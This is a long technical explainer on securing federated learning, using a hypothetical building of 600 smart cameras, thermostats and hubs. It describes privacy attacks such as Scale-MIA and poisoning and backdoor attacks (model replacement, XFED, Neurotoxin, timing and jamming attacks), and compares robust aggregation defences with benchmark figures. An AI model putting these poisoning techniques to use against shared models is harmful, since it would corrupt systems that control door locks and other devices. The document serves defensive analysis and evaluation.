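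If the hub lost its connection before replying, its masks would stay in the total and corrupt it. To prevent this, the devices give one another shares of their secrets in advance. If enough devices remain connected, they can use these shares to help the server remove the leftover masks. Each device also adds a second, private mask. Without it, the server could declare a slow device missing, remove its masks, and read its contribution when it arrived. The protocol still works if up to a third of the devices drop out. With 1,024 devices and about a million parameters, each device sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

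The 600 devices that train the occupancy model would form 179,700 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that a later version, SecAgg+, reduces the work by having each device share masks with only a few others.

The sum can still leak private information. A server that fills a round with fake devices can subtract their known contributions from the sum to get the one real device's contribution. It can also tamper with the model so that the sum reveals the training data directly, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) did in *Scale-MIA*. Their server trains a decoder to rebuild images from the model's compressed internal descriptions of them. It then sets one layer of the shared model so that each neuron responds above a different brightness level. If only one image falls between two levels, the difference between the two neurons' entries in the sum gives that image's description, from which the decoder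 rebuilds the image.

The table shows the share of recognisable images that the attack recovered from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The batch size is the total number of images across all the devices, and there were normally eight devices.

| Model | 64 images | 256 images | 512 images | 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 93% | 85% | 71% | 48% |
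| VGG | 96% | 85% | 73% | 50% |
| AlexNet | 91% | 73% | 50% | Not reported |
| ResNet | 92% | 71% | 49% | Not reported |
| Vision transformer | 77% | 54% | 38% | Not reported |

Large rounds are a good defence because more images share a brightness level and blur together. If all 600 devices in the building trained on 32 images each, the round would include 19,200 images. A malicious server could choose smaller rounds, so the devices should refuse to join a round below a minimum size, and they need some way to confirm that the other participants are real.

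The attack also requires two consecutive linear layers, which some models lack, and a decoder trained on similar pictures, though 500 images were enough in one test. In batches of 256, a decoder trained on one kind of butterfly recovered 79% of the images of another kind, but only 47% of frog images. Using five training steps instead of one barely reduced the attack's success, so Wang and Li's point about multiple steps may hold only for much longer local training.

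### Clipping and adding noise

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but it does not limit what the finished model reveals about its training data. Differential privacy limits this by making any given result almost as likely with any one participant's data as without it.

The first step is to clip each contribution to a maximum norm, C. The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the contribution (3, 4) has norm 5. If C is 2, the device multiplies both numbers by 2/5 and sends (1.2, 1.6). A contribution with a norm below C stays the same. The second step is to add random noise in proportion to C, large enough to hide whether any one contribution was included.

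The parameter epsilon (ε) measures how well the noise does this. For any two datasets that differ in one participant's data, and any set S of possible results:

Probability of S with the data ≤ e^ε × probability of S without it

With an epsilon of 0.1, one participant's data can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. An epsilon of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an epsilon of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. Most practical systems also allow a tiny probability, called delta, that the bound fails. The guarantee weakens with each round, and in the simplest calculation the epsilons of separate rounds add up.

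The NIST contest shows that a strong privacy guarantee can have serious drawbacks. Each record's influence was clipped, which hides individual records rather than whole participants. De Carvalho Bertoli measured the models' accuracy in a separate simulation.

| Setting | Accuracy of the membership attack (guessing: about 26%) | Accuracy of the model (guessing: about 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53% | About 93% |
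| ε = 200 | 38% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 16–47% |

At epsilon 200 the formal privacy guarantee is worthless, since it allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 7 × 10^86, yet the noise still made the attack less accurate. At epsilon 10 the attack did no better than guessing, but the model was nearly useless. Keeping a model useful under this noise is hard with four participants who have little data, and the same noise would do less harm to a sum of 600 contributions. But if each of the 600 devices adds the full amount to its own contribution, the total noise is about 24 times (the square root of 600) what a trusted server would add once.

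A quoted epsilon needs checking. Shi and colleagues report that *Scale-MIA* still recovered 93% of images in batches of 64 at epsilon 1. By the definition above, an attack with that success rate should also recover about 34% of images that no device had trained on, which is implausible. The noise in that test presumably protected individual images from the server less than the stated epsilon implies. A buyer should ask the maker whether its epsilon covers one image or a whole household, how many rounds it covers, and whether it limits what the server can learn.

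### Inspecting contributions that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides a poisoner's contribution along with everyone else's. If the thermostat in the example had sent a masked 60 instead of 12, the server would have obtained a total of 73, with no way to tell which device was responsible or whether anything was wrong. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that masking lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters. Many aggregation rules that resist poisoning compare contributions with one another, while existing secure aggregation mainly computes sums. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is unclear whether the two can work together.

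One compromise is for each device to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its contribution is within a size limit without revealing the contribution. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) adds such proofs to secure aggregation and needs three rounds of messages per sum, whatever the number of devices. The best earlier system with similar guarantees needs 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 devices, though *Armadillo* requires about 1.6 times as much computation on each device. The parameters in its experiments are set for attackers who control at most 5% of devices, but a flaw in the building's cameras could give attackers control of 33%.

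The proof also doesn't show what effect a contribution has. If the size limit is B, one malicious thermostat among 600 devices can move the average by at most B/600, but 200 cameras working together can move it by up to B/3. They could use all of that influence to plant a backdoor, even if each contribution is an ordinary size.

Splitting the server in two allows closer inspection of each device's contribution. The device sends one random-looking share to each server, and the servers test the contribution together without either being able to read it. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, each server learns only which contributions passed and their sum. If the two servers collude, however, they can read the contributions. Ma and colleagues think independent servers are rarely realistic within one company and costly to arrange outside it. This may be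 easier in the apartment building, where two competing makers could each run a server.

A third option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor where a program can examine each contribution while hiding it from the server's operator. Attestation lets devices check which program is running there. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that this approach requires less work from devices than cryptographic protocols do, which suits thermostats. But the operator still controls what goes into the protected area and when. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes how an operator could exploit this to manipulate which devices take part and to repeat an aggregation. An operator who ran the same sum with and without one camera's contribution could subtract the results to recover that contribution.

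The server can also add up contributions in small groups and compare the totals. With 30 groups of 20, a single compromised camera affects only one total, but each contribution is hidden among 20 instead of 600. If 200 cameras are compromised and the groups are random, each group has about a 0.03% chance of containing none of them, so the server would almost certainly have no clean total to compare with the others.

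Every compromise requires trusting somebody, so the choice depends on which failure would be worse. For the occupancy model, poisoning is the greater danger because the model influences door locks. The safest arrangement is probably to keep footage in the flat, train only on movement counts and temperatures, and have a server that the residents trust inspect each contribution and then delete it. If the model needed footage, secure aggregation would be worth using despite its drawbacks, but the hubs should not then rely on the model alone to decide whether to bolt a door.

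## Filtering out harmful contributions to a shared model

A server that can read every contribution must still decide how much each one counts. The formula it uses to combine them, called the aggregation rule, largely determines what a poisoner can achieve. Most of the rules below compare contributions with one another, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. They are easiest to understand when all contributions to a round arrive together and come from the same version of the model. Stale contributions, which devices computed from an older version, need separate treatment.

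### How one attacker can control an average

Federated averaging adds the mean of the contributions to the current model:

new model = current model + (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here n is the number of devices in the round, and gᵢ is the contribution from device i, a list with one number for each parameter. Some servers give more weight to devices with more data, but then they have to rely on the amount each device reports.

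Consider a single parameter. Nine honest devices submit 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. A tenth device, under an attacker's control, submits −41. The mean is now (9 − 41)/10 = −3.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction, and more than three times as far as it should have moved in the right one. The attacker can choose almost any result this way. To produce a mean of m, the tenth device submits 10m − 9. As Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, point out, one malicious participant is enough to defeat plain averaging. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything at all.)

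An attacker doesn't need to know the honest values exactly. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model, multiplies its difference from the current model by roughly the number of participants, and sends the server the result. When the server averages the updates, it divides by that number, which cancels the multiplication and leaves a model close to the attacker's.

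The simplest remedy is to limit the size of each contribution. If the server limited every value in the example to between −1.3 and 1.3, the mean would be 0.77. This limit works tolerably against one attacker but much less well against several.

### Rules that ignore outliers

The median rule sorts the submitted values for each parameter and takes the middle one. With ten values it takes the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, here 0.95. The result would be the same if the attacker submitted −41 million. The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With k = 1 it discards −41 and 1.3, and the remaining eight values average 0.96. The server has to choose k without knowing how many attackers there are. Some extreme values stay in the average if k is too low, but a k that is too high discards much of what honest devices have learned.

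Krum compares whole contributions instead of single parameters, and it picks one of them rather than blending them. If the server expects at most f attackers, it gives each contribution this score:

score of gᵢ = sum of the squared distances from gᵢ to its n − f − 2 nearest contributions

The contribution with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model. In the example, f = 1, so each score covers seven neighbours. The honest value of 1.0 scores 0.21, the lowest of the ten, and −41 scores about 12,306.

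Krum needs at least 2f + 3 contributors to tolerate f attackers. With exactly that many, each contribution is scored on its distance from its f + 1 nearest neighbours. An attacker has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least two of those neighbours must be honest, and attackers cannot get a perfect score by submitting identical contributions far from everyone else's. In the apartment building, 600 contributors would allow for 298 attackers, which is enough for a takeover of the 200 cameras but not of the cameras and hubs together. Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, needs 4f + 3 contributors, so it would allow for only 149 attackers, fewer than the number of cameras.

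### Comparing contributions with trusted data

All these rules assume that the majority is honest. FLTrust replaces that assumption with a small dataset that the server's operator has checked. In each round, the server trains on this dataset to produce a reference contribution of its own, g₀, and then does three things:

1. It measures the angle between each device's contribution and g₀. The cosine of the angle becomes the contribution's weight, with negative cosines set to zero.
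2. It rescales every contribution to the same norm as g₀.
3. It takes the weighted average of the rescaled contributions.

Suppose g₀ is (3, 4), which has norm 5. An honest camera submits (8, 6). Its cosine similarity to g₀ is 0.96, so the camera gets nearly full weight, and the server shrinks its contribution to (4, 3), which also has norm 5. An attacker submits (−30, −40), which points the opposite way and gets no weight. Attackers therefore gain nothing by submitting updates directly opposite to g₀, even if they are a large majority.

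The trusted dataset is difficult to source. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that a server holding users' data defeats the purpose of federated learning, but they recommend FLTrust where an operator can collect such a dataset. Recordings from paid volunteers would avoid the privacy problem, but they have to resemble what the devices record. In one *XFED* test, on shoppers' purchases, making the trusted dataset more lopsided cut the model's accuracy from 74% to 62%. If the building's volunteers all worked office hours, the server would give little weight to updates from the night workers' cameras.

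### Harmful contributions that look honest

An attacker who knows that the server discards outliers can submit values within the honest range. Suppose four attackers join the nine honest devices and each submits 0.8, as one honest device also did. Plain averaging gives 0.94. The median gives 0.9, and the trimmed mean, discarding four values from each end, gives 0.88. Krum picks 0.8, because the five identical values are one another's nearest neighbours. All three protective rules do worse here than plain averaging. The error is small, but the attackers can repeat it in every round and for every parameter.

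Zhang and colleagues describe several attacks that work on this principle. In one, called A Little Is Enough, the attackers estimate the mean and spread of the honest values for each parameter and submit values slightly to one side of the mean. In another, Min-Max, they move their contribution as far as they can while keeping it no farther from any honest contribution than the two most different honest contributions are from each other. A third exploits the fact that the rules usually guarantee only that the result will be close to the honest mean. Honest contributions shrink as training settles down, so if the honest mean is 0.05 and the attackers shift the result down by 0.1, the result is still close to the mean but moves the model in the opposite direction.

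Backdoors are even harder to filter, because the attacker wants the model to keep working. In the benchmark's backdoor tests, a malicious participant typically added the trigger to 20 of every 64 training images and gave those images false labels. It trained on the other 44 normally, so much of its contribution was useful. A compromised camera could do the same with the pattern on the delivery bag.

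Attackers have refined backdoor attacks in at least three ways. They can split the trigger, so that each device teaches the model only a fragment and the backdoor activates when the fragments appear together. They can use rare inputs, such as an unusual style of handwriting, because few honest devices have examples that would correct the model. The Neurotoxin attack mainly changes parameters that honest devices rarely alter, which helps the backdoor survive many rounds of honest training.

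### Honest devices that look suspicious

A camera in a night worker's flat learns that people are asleep at noon. Its contributions differ from most of the others for a legitimate reason, but the median ignores them and Krum will almost never choose them, so the shared model works badly for that household. Wide differences between honest devices also help attackers, because a harmful contribution can lie farther from the centre without standing out.

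Zhang and colleagues tested how differences in participants' data affect these defenses. They trained a model to read handwritten digits, first giving every participant a similar mix of digits and then giving each a different mix. When participants took one training step per round, the model's average accuracy under attacks meant to ruin it fell from 92% to 52% with the median and from 94% to 55% with FLAME, which groups contributions by direction, limits their size and adds noise. With FLTrust, accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%.

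Some filtering rules try to use the differences between honest devices to identify attackers. FoolsGold gives less weight to contributions that are too similar, on the assumption that honest devices vary while devices run by one attacker behave alike. Mouri and colleagues found that it performed erratically, with poor results when there were few attackers. It might also penalise honest devices in a building where many flats have the same layout and thermostat, because their contributions would be similar.

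Another approach is to correct unusual contributions instead of rejecting them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, explain that devices' models drift apart within a round as they take more training steps on different data. In their method, each device compares its contribution with a running average of earlier changes to the shared model and turns it partway towards the average's direction, going further when the two disagree more. A hijacked device could skip this step, and attackers who influenced earlier rounds would also have influenced the running average. For hostile networks, Xiao and colleagues therefore compute the reference direction from a vetted dataset on the server, as FLTrust does.

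### How the rules perform in tests

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using two training methods and data that was either similar or dissimilar across devices, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives averages for some of the rules. Untargeted attacks are meant to ruin the model's accuracy, while targeted attacks, nearly all of them backdoors, are meant to cause particular mistakes. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95% on digits and 71% on photographs.

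| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks: digits | Photographs | Success of targeted attacks: digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Size limit only | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 9% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |

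No rule did best on every test. A size limit helps preserve accuracy but barely affects backdoors. Krum blocks many backdoors, presumably because it usually picks an honest contribution and discards all the others. However, it did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on the digits. FLTrust kept the model accurate but let nearly half of the targeted attacks on photographs succeed.

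The number of attackers matters more for some rules than for others. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 5 to 24 of 50 participants, accuracy on the digits under untargeted attacks fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but by only about 1 with FLTrust. Computing time shouldn't determine which rule a server handling 600 devices uses. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which is very quick. One defence that inspects models in detail took 1.7 million times as long as averaging.

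Fang and colleagues argue that the older rules can be strengthened rather than replaced. Their method, FoundationFL, builds two extreme contributions, one from the highest values submitted for each parameter and one from the lowest. It then finds the real contribution farthest from both extremes, adds many copies of it to the pool, and applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged pool. The copies make the pool more uniform, so outliers have less effect.

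When 20% of participants were attackers, FoundationFL withstood attacks much better than the trimmed mean. An attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean raised its error rate to 27% on the digits and 79% on the photographs, compared with 5% and 25% for FoundationFL. A backdoor that succeeded 96% of the time against the trimmed mean succeeded 2% of the time against FoundationFL. With 45% attackers, FoundationFL's error rate on the digits stayed at or below 12%, but with 50%, one attack pushed it as high as 64%.

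The weak point is the server's choice of which contribution to copy. When Fang and colleagues had the server use the chosen contribution alone, one attack raised the error rate to 91%, which suggests that the server had chosen an attacker's. In most of their tests, the server added 50 copies to 100 contributions. If it copied an attacker's contribution, the copies and the contributions from 20 attackers would make up 47% of the pool, just short of a majority. If the server chose a contribution from one of 200 hijacked cameras in the building, the cameras' contributions and 300 copies would make up 56%. Fang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the copies but know the rule and all the contributions, so an attacker could work out which contribution the server will choose. None of the attacks they describe was designed to exploit that choice.

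A newer attack shows how quickly such rankings can change. Many earlier attacks required hijacked devices to exchange information so that their contributions would match. In XFED, the attack that gave Mouri and colleagues' paper its name, each device works alone:

1. It trains normally to find out what an honest contribution would be.
2. It looks at how much the shared model has changed from round to round, which indicates how much variation the server tolerates.
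3. It shifts its contribution by about that much in the direction opposite to honest learning.

The next table shows how much the stronger of two versions of XFED reduced accuracy, in percentage points, when 20% of devices were malicious. Multi-Krum averages several of the contributions with the best Krum scores. EMNIST is a larger collection of handwritten characters. In the EMNIST test, the server picked 500 of 50,000 simulated devices for each round.

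| Aggregation rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81 | 77 | 61 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 51 | 21 |
| Median | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 22 | 16 |
| FLAME | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 9 | 2 |

FLAME, one of the better defences in the benchmark, barely helped against XFED. On MNIST, XFED defeated FLAME and four other defences when only 5% of participants were attackers. A defence's success against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop a new one. FLTrust is the main exception. It held up well against untargeted attacks in both studies, probably because its reference doesn't depend on what the participants send. Where no trusted data is available, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of devices are malicious.

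### How many devices an attacker can realistically control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that research had exaggerated the danger by assuming too many attackers. Mouri and colleagues, who reject the paper's conclusion, summarize it as claiming that coordinating so many hijacked devices would be costly and easy to detect, and that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems.

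The argument about numbers is convincing for very large networks. An attacker would have to hijack 200,000 phones to control 20% of a million. Hijacking 100 is more plausible, but if the server picked 500 phones at random each round, a hijacked one would take part in only about one round in 20, and honest training could undo the harm in the rounds between. The conclusion about plain averaging still goes too far, because without a limit on the size of each update, one hijacked phone could wreck the model in a single round.

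Mouri and colleagues reply that malware can spread silently to many devices and that XFED removes the need to coordinate them. Their examples, such as the Joker malware on Android phones, show that attackers can infect devices at scale, but not that anyone has used infected devices to poison a shared model. The phone keyboard attack that the paper outlines is hypothetical, and the 20% in its main experiments is an assumption.

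However, the argument from large numbers fails wherever a few manufacturers supply most of the participants, because security depends on how many separate break-ins an attacker needs. In the apartment building, one flaw in the cameras would be enough for an attacker to pass 20%.

Faking devices may be cheaper than hijacking them. An attacker can run software on a rented server that behaves like many thermostats, and 150 fakes alongside the building's 600 real devices would make up 20% of the total. Mouri and colleagues tested MPAF, an existing attack in which all the fake participants pull the shared model towards one the attacker has chosen. On the digits, the attack lowered accuracy by 85 points under plain averaging but only 5 under the median. Filtering stops these crude fakes fairly well, but a fake with some plausible data of its own could imitate honest devices more closely.

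The server can make fake devices much harder to create by requiring each device to prove its identity with a key that its manufacturer installed, and by accepting only one contribution per key in each round. An attacker who copied the key from a smart plug could then impersonate that plug but could not use the key to pose as 100 devices. These checks don't stop hijacked devices from contributing, because those devices have genuine keys.

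A flaw usually affects only one maker's devices, so the server should defend against hijacking by picking equal numbers of devices from each maker in every round. If it picked 30 of the 600 devices at random while all the cameras were compromised, cameras would make up at least half of the group, enough to defeat most filtering rules, in about 4% of rounds. If it picked ten devices from each maker, cameras would always make up exactly a third.

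The server could also combine each maker's contributions separately and take the median of the three results for each parameter. If one maker's devices were compromised, the median would still lie between the other two makers' results. This method assumes that an attacker captures all of a maker's devices together, which fits the building better than treating the 600 devices as independent. But the model could lose accuracy, because uncompromised cameras and thermostats may learn different things. A flaw in a component shared by two makers would also let an attacker compromise both and control the median.

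The evidence supports using trusted reference data where the operator can get it, limiting how much any one maker can influence the shared model, and assuming that some backdoors will get through. The server therefore also needs a way to remove poisoned contributions discovered later.

### Learning without a server

Some networks have no server to do the filtering. In peer-to-peer learning, each device trains its own copy of the model, exchanges copies with its neighbours and averages what it receives, as the sensors that Allayev and Rahman simulated do with their temperature maps. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, write the averaging step like this:

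new model of device i = sum of wᵢⱼ × (model of device j), over device i and its neighbours

Device i gives neighbour j's model the weight wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where dᵢ and dⱼ are their numbers of neighbours, and gives the remaining weight to its own model. In a ring, where every device has two neighbours, all three weights are one third. An attacker in the ring therefore supplies a third of each neighbour's new model, compared with 2% if a server averaged 50 devices equally. After another round, a ninth of what it sent has reached the devices two steps away. The attacker's influence weakens with distance, so its position in the network matters.

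Gabrielli and Tolomei asked which devices an attacker should compromise. Their method uses only the network's layout to add up how much of the attackers' models would reach the honest devices over all of training. It adds one attacker at a time, choosing the device that increases this total most, and then tries swapping each chosen device for another. Considering the attackers together avoids redundantly placing two in the same neighbourhood.

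The experiments used the MNIST digits, with 5 attackers among 50 devices, 30 rounds and six network shapes. When devices combined models by plain averaging, randomly placed attackers reduced honest devices' accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the shape, and well-placed attackers reduced it by about 21 points in every shape. Placement made a larger difference for backdoors. In a network with a densely connected core and a sparse edge, the backdoor's success rate rose from 17% with random placement to 61% with the best placement. In a more evenly connected network, it rose only from 41% to 45%.

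The placement of attackers in a test can also make a defence look better than it is. Under BALANCE, a rule for networks without a server, a device accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the device's own, and the limit tightens during training. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the original evaluation's set-up of 20 devices with 4 attackers. In a randomly connected network, the backdoor succeeded 39% of the time, and moving the attackers to better positions raised that to 99.8%. In a ring, moving them raised it from 16% to 82%. In some cases, BALANCE spread the backdoor more effectively than plain averaging did, perhaps because it rejected some honest models while the backdoored ones stayed within the limit.

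These attackers knew the whole network, the network never changed, and every device had similar data. A burglar would know less about the network. But a tester should still place the simulated attackers where they can do the most harm. If they are placed arbitrarily, a defence may appear to work only because the attackers were in poor positions.

If the building's devices learned this way, the hubs would probably form the core, with each flat's camera and thermostat at the edge, so the hubs would need the strongest protection. Each device would also have few contributions to compare. A thermostat with four neighbours would have five models, including its own, and Krum would allow for only one attacker among them. The building has an internet connection, so it can use a server, which is safer because it can compare all 600 contributions. Sensors on a remote bridge may not be able to use a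 server. Their maker could install a small set of recordings of known faults in each sensor at the factory, so that it can test a neighbour's model before learning from it.

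## Handling contributions that arrive late

Most of the filtering rules above compare contributions that arrive together and are based on the same version of the model. Many devices can't deliver them that way. If the server stops waiting for slow devices, it has fewer contributions to compare, and attackers can gain influence by choosing when and how often to contribute.

### Why devices can't learn in rounds

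A synchronous server finishes one round before it starts the next, so each round lasts until the slowest device it is waiting for has finished. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, point out that devices commonly train only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and that their connections may be slow or unavailable. In the building, a hub might finish training in seconds, a battery-powered thermostat that wakes for a few minutes an hour could take all day, and a camera might lose its connection halfway through.

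The server can invite more devices than it needs and use the fastest replies. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that invited 30% extra. Inviting extra devices wastes the slower ones' work and biases the model towards fast ones, so the occupancy model might rarely learn from the thermostats. Larger rounds also bring diminishing returns. In the paper's tests, going from 100 devices per round to 1,000 cut the number of rounds needed by less than half.

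### Using each model as it arrives

In asynchronous learning, the server changes the shared model whenever a device replies. Xie and colleagues use this rule:

new model = (1 − a) × current model + a × received model

The received model is the version the device started from plus the device's contribution. Its staleness, s, is the number of times the server has changed the shared model since it sent that version.

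Suppose one parameter stood at 10 when a thermostat fetched the model. The thermostat's data suggest a slightly higher value, so it sends back 11. Meanwhile, contributions from other devices have moved the parameter to 14. If a is 0.6, the new value is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 11 = 12.2. The thermostat's data called for a higher value, but the server has lowered it. To limit this effect, the server can shrink a as staleness grows:

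a = a₀ × (1 + s)^(−p)

With a₀ = 0.6 and p = 0.5, a staleness of 15 reduces a to 0.15, so the parameter falls only to 13.55. The next table compares this formula with a constant a and with a "hinge" that gives full weight up to a staleness of 4 and very little after that.

| Staleness | Constant a | Gradual reduction | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
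| 99 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |

Xie and colleagues tested these options on small colour photographs divided among 100 simulated devices, with staleness of up to 16. Greater staleness slowed learning, but not disastrously, and shrinking *a* always worked better than keeping it constant.

Counting versions is a crude measure because an old contribution may still be useful if the model has barely changed. *FedPSA* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares models' behaviour instead. Each device uses a shared batch of examples to measure how sensitive its model is to changes in each parameter. The server then gives more weight to devices whose results resemble those of the current shared model. This makes sense for honest devices, but a hijacked one could presumably report whatever results would give it the most weight.

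Version counts can be faked in the same way. In Xie and colleagues' algorithm, the device returns its model with the number of the version it started from, so a hijacked camera could attach a false number. The server should keep its own record of which version it sent to each device. Even then, a hijacked camera can skip training and reply immediately, so its update isn't stale and gets full weight, while an update from an honest but slow thermostat gets much less. Staleness weighting corrects for honest delays and shouldn't be treated as a defence against poisoning.

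### Waiting for a buffer to fill

As a compromise, FedBuff, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, lets devices train at their own pace, but the server stores their contributions in a buffer and updates the model only once it has K of them. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) treats plain asynchronous learning as the special case where K is 1.

A buffer also reduces staleness, because the model changes less often. For example, if a device would be at most 60 versions behind when the server uses each contribution immediately, it would be at most 6 behind with K = 10. Nguyen and colleagues found that K = 10 worked well across their tests without tuning. FedBuff was 3.3 times as efficient as synchronous learning and up to 2.5 times as efficient as the method of Xie and colleagues.

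Buffering makes secure aggregation possible because the server needs only the sum of the K contributions. But the usual masks may not cancel when a buffer mixes contributions from different rounds. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So and Güler, 2021) explains this problem and presents a protocol that avoids it. A sum of 10 contributions also hides each home's contribution less well than a sum of 600 would.

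### How attackers can exploit timing

A server that uses each contribution as soon as it arrives has no others to compare it with. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) adds that collecting several successive contributions may not help, because one attacker could have sent them all. The mixing rule is especially vulnerable to attack because, with a mixing weight of a = 0.6, a single hijacked camera supplies 60% of the next model.

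Honest contributions also become harder to recognise. When the thermostat in the example trained, its data supported a value higher than 10. If the best value is 13 and the parameter has since overshot to 14, up-to-date devices will submit negative changes, and the thermostat's late +1 will look like an attempt to push the model the wrong way. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, consider this the main difficulty in defending asynchronous learning. A filter strict enough to stop such attacks may also reject honest updates from the slowest devices.

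The third problem is that a device gains influence by contributing more often. Suppose an attacker controls 60 of the building's 600 devices and makes each contribute five times a day, while the other 540 each contribute once. The attacker then supplies 300 of the 840 daily contributions, or 36%, with only 10% of the devices.

Buffers don't solve this, because half or more of the contributions in a buffer can be malicious, which is enough to defeat the median and similar rules. The table shows how often that would happen in a buffer of ten if each contribution were an independent random draw.

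| Hijacked devices | Contributions per day from each | Share of all contributions | Buffers at least half malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10% | 0.16% |
| 60 | 5 | 36% | 26% |
| 200 (all the cameras) | 1 | 33% | 21% |
| 200 (all the cameras) | 5 | 71% | 96% |

The server would process one such buffer about every ten days in the first row and about 22 a day in the second. Raising K to 50 would cut the 26% to about 2.7% but would also slow learning. The recommendation of K = 10 came from tests of speed and accuracy that included no poisoners.

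An attacker can also interfere with the timing of honest devices. *FLINT* (2026) describes an attack that uses patterns in 5G radio signals to work out what kind of model a device is training, then jams chosen devices. In synchronous learning, jamming one device stalled the whole round, which delayed training but did not reduce accuracy. In asynchronous learning, the server carried on with fewer contributions and received stale ones from the jammed devices. The damage there could outlast the jamming. Continuous jamming raised the model's test loss, a measure of its error, by 6.66 over the baseline.

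This attack doesn't require hijacked devices, but it would work well in combination with them. If the attacker with 60 fast hijacked devices also jammed half of the honest devices, the hijacked ones would supply 53% of contributions.

### What a quota changes

The obvious remedy is to limit how often each device may contribute. With a quota of one contribution per device per day, the attacker's 60 devices go back to supplying 10% of contributions, and the chance of a half-malicious buffer falls from 26% to 0.16%.

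The period over which each device's contributions are limited matters. A limit of one per buffer would do very little here, because ten different hijacked devices could fill a buffer together. Even with a daily quota, the 60 devices could all wait until three in the morning to contribute, filling six buffers in a row. The server can prevent this by collecting contributions for several hours and then assigning them to buffers at random.

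A quota also requires knowing which device sent each contribution, so it needs the manufacturer-installed keys described earlier. It does not protect against a flaw in all 200 cameras, because those cameras would still dominate about a fifth of buffers.

Kardam, an early asynchronous defence, has a stricter kind of limit. Xie and colleagues report that it needs honest devices to supply at least q + 1 of any 2q + 1 consecutive contributions, where q is the number of attackers, and argue that real systems would struggle to meet this condition. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls Kardam's frequency filter too harsh for asynchronous systems. A thermostat that reconnects after a week and sends several contributions might trigger the filter, whereas a daily quota would only delay some of them.

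### Testing each contribution against trusted data

If the server has some data of its own, it can judge a contribution without waiting for others. Zeno++ does this in three steps:

1. As in FLTrust, the server computes a reference contribution, v, from its trusted data and rescales the arriving contribution to the same norm. The result is g.
2. It calculates a score, γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖². The first term estimates how much g would reduce the model's error on the trusted data, and the second penalises large changes. (γ is the size of the server's step and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.)
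3. It uses g if the score is above a threshold.

The guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove sets no limit on the number of attackers or how late devices may be. An attacker who contributes more often gets more attempts, but each one has to pass the test. Zeno++ works without identifying who sent a contribution. But as with FLTrust, the trusted data must resemble the devices' data, and the server has to recompute v regularly as the model changes.

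AFLGuard also computes a reference, but it accepts a contribution only if its distance from the reference is below a set multiple of the reference's norm. Fang and colleagues criticise Zeno++ for relying mainly on direction, because an honest contribution may point slightly away from the reference if it is late or comes from an unusual home.

Their own test has a similar trade-off, because any limit loose enough to accept honest contributions that point away from the reference will also accept some hostile ones. Suppose the reference is (3, 4), with norm 5, and an honest but stale contribution is (−1, 0.5), which points slightly away from it. The distance between them is 5.3. If the limit is 1 times the reference's norm, or 5, the server rejects the contribution. If the limit is 1.5 times the norm, or 7.5, the server accepts it, but would also accept (−1.4, −1.9), which pushes the model almost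 directly backwards.

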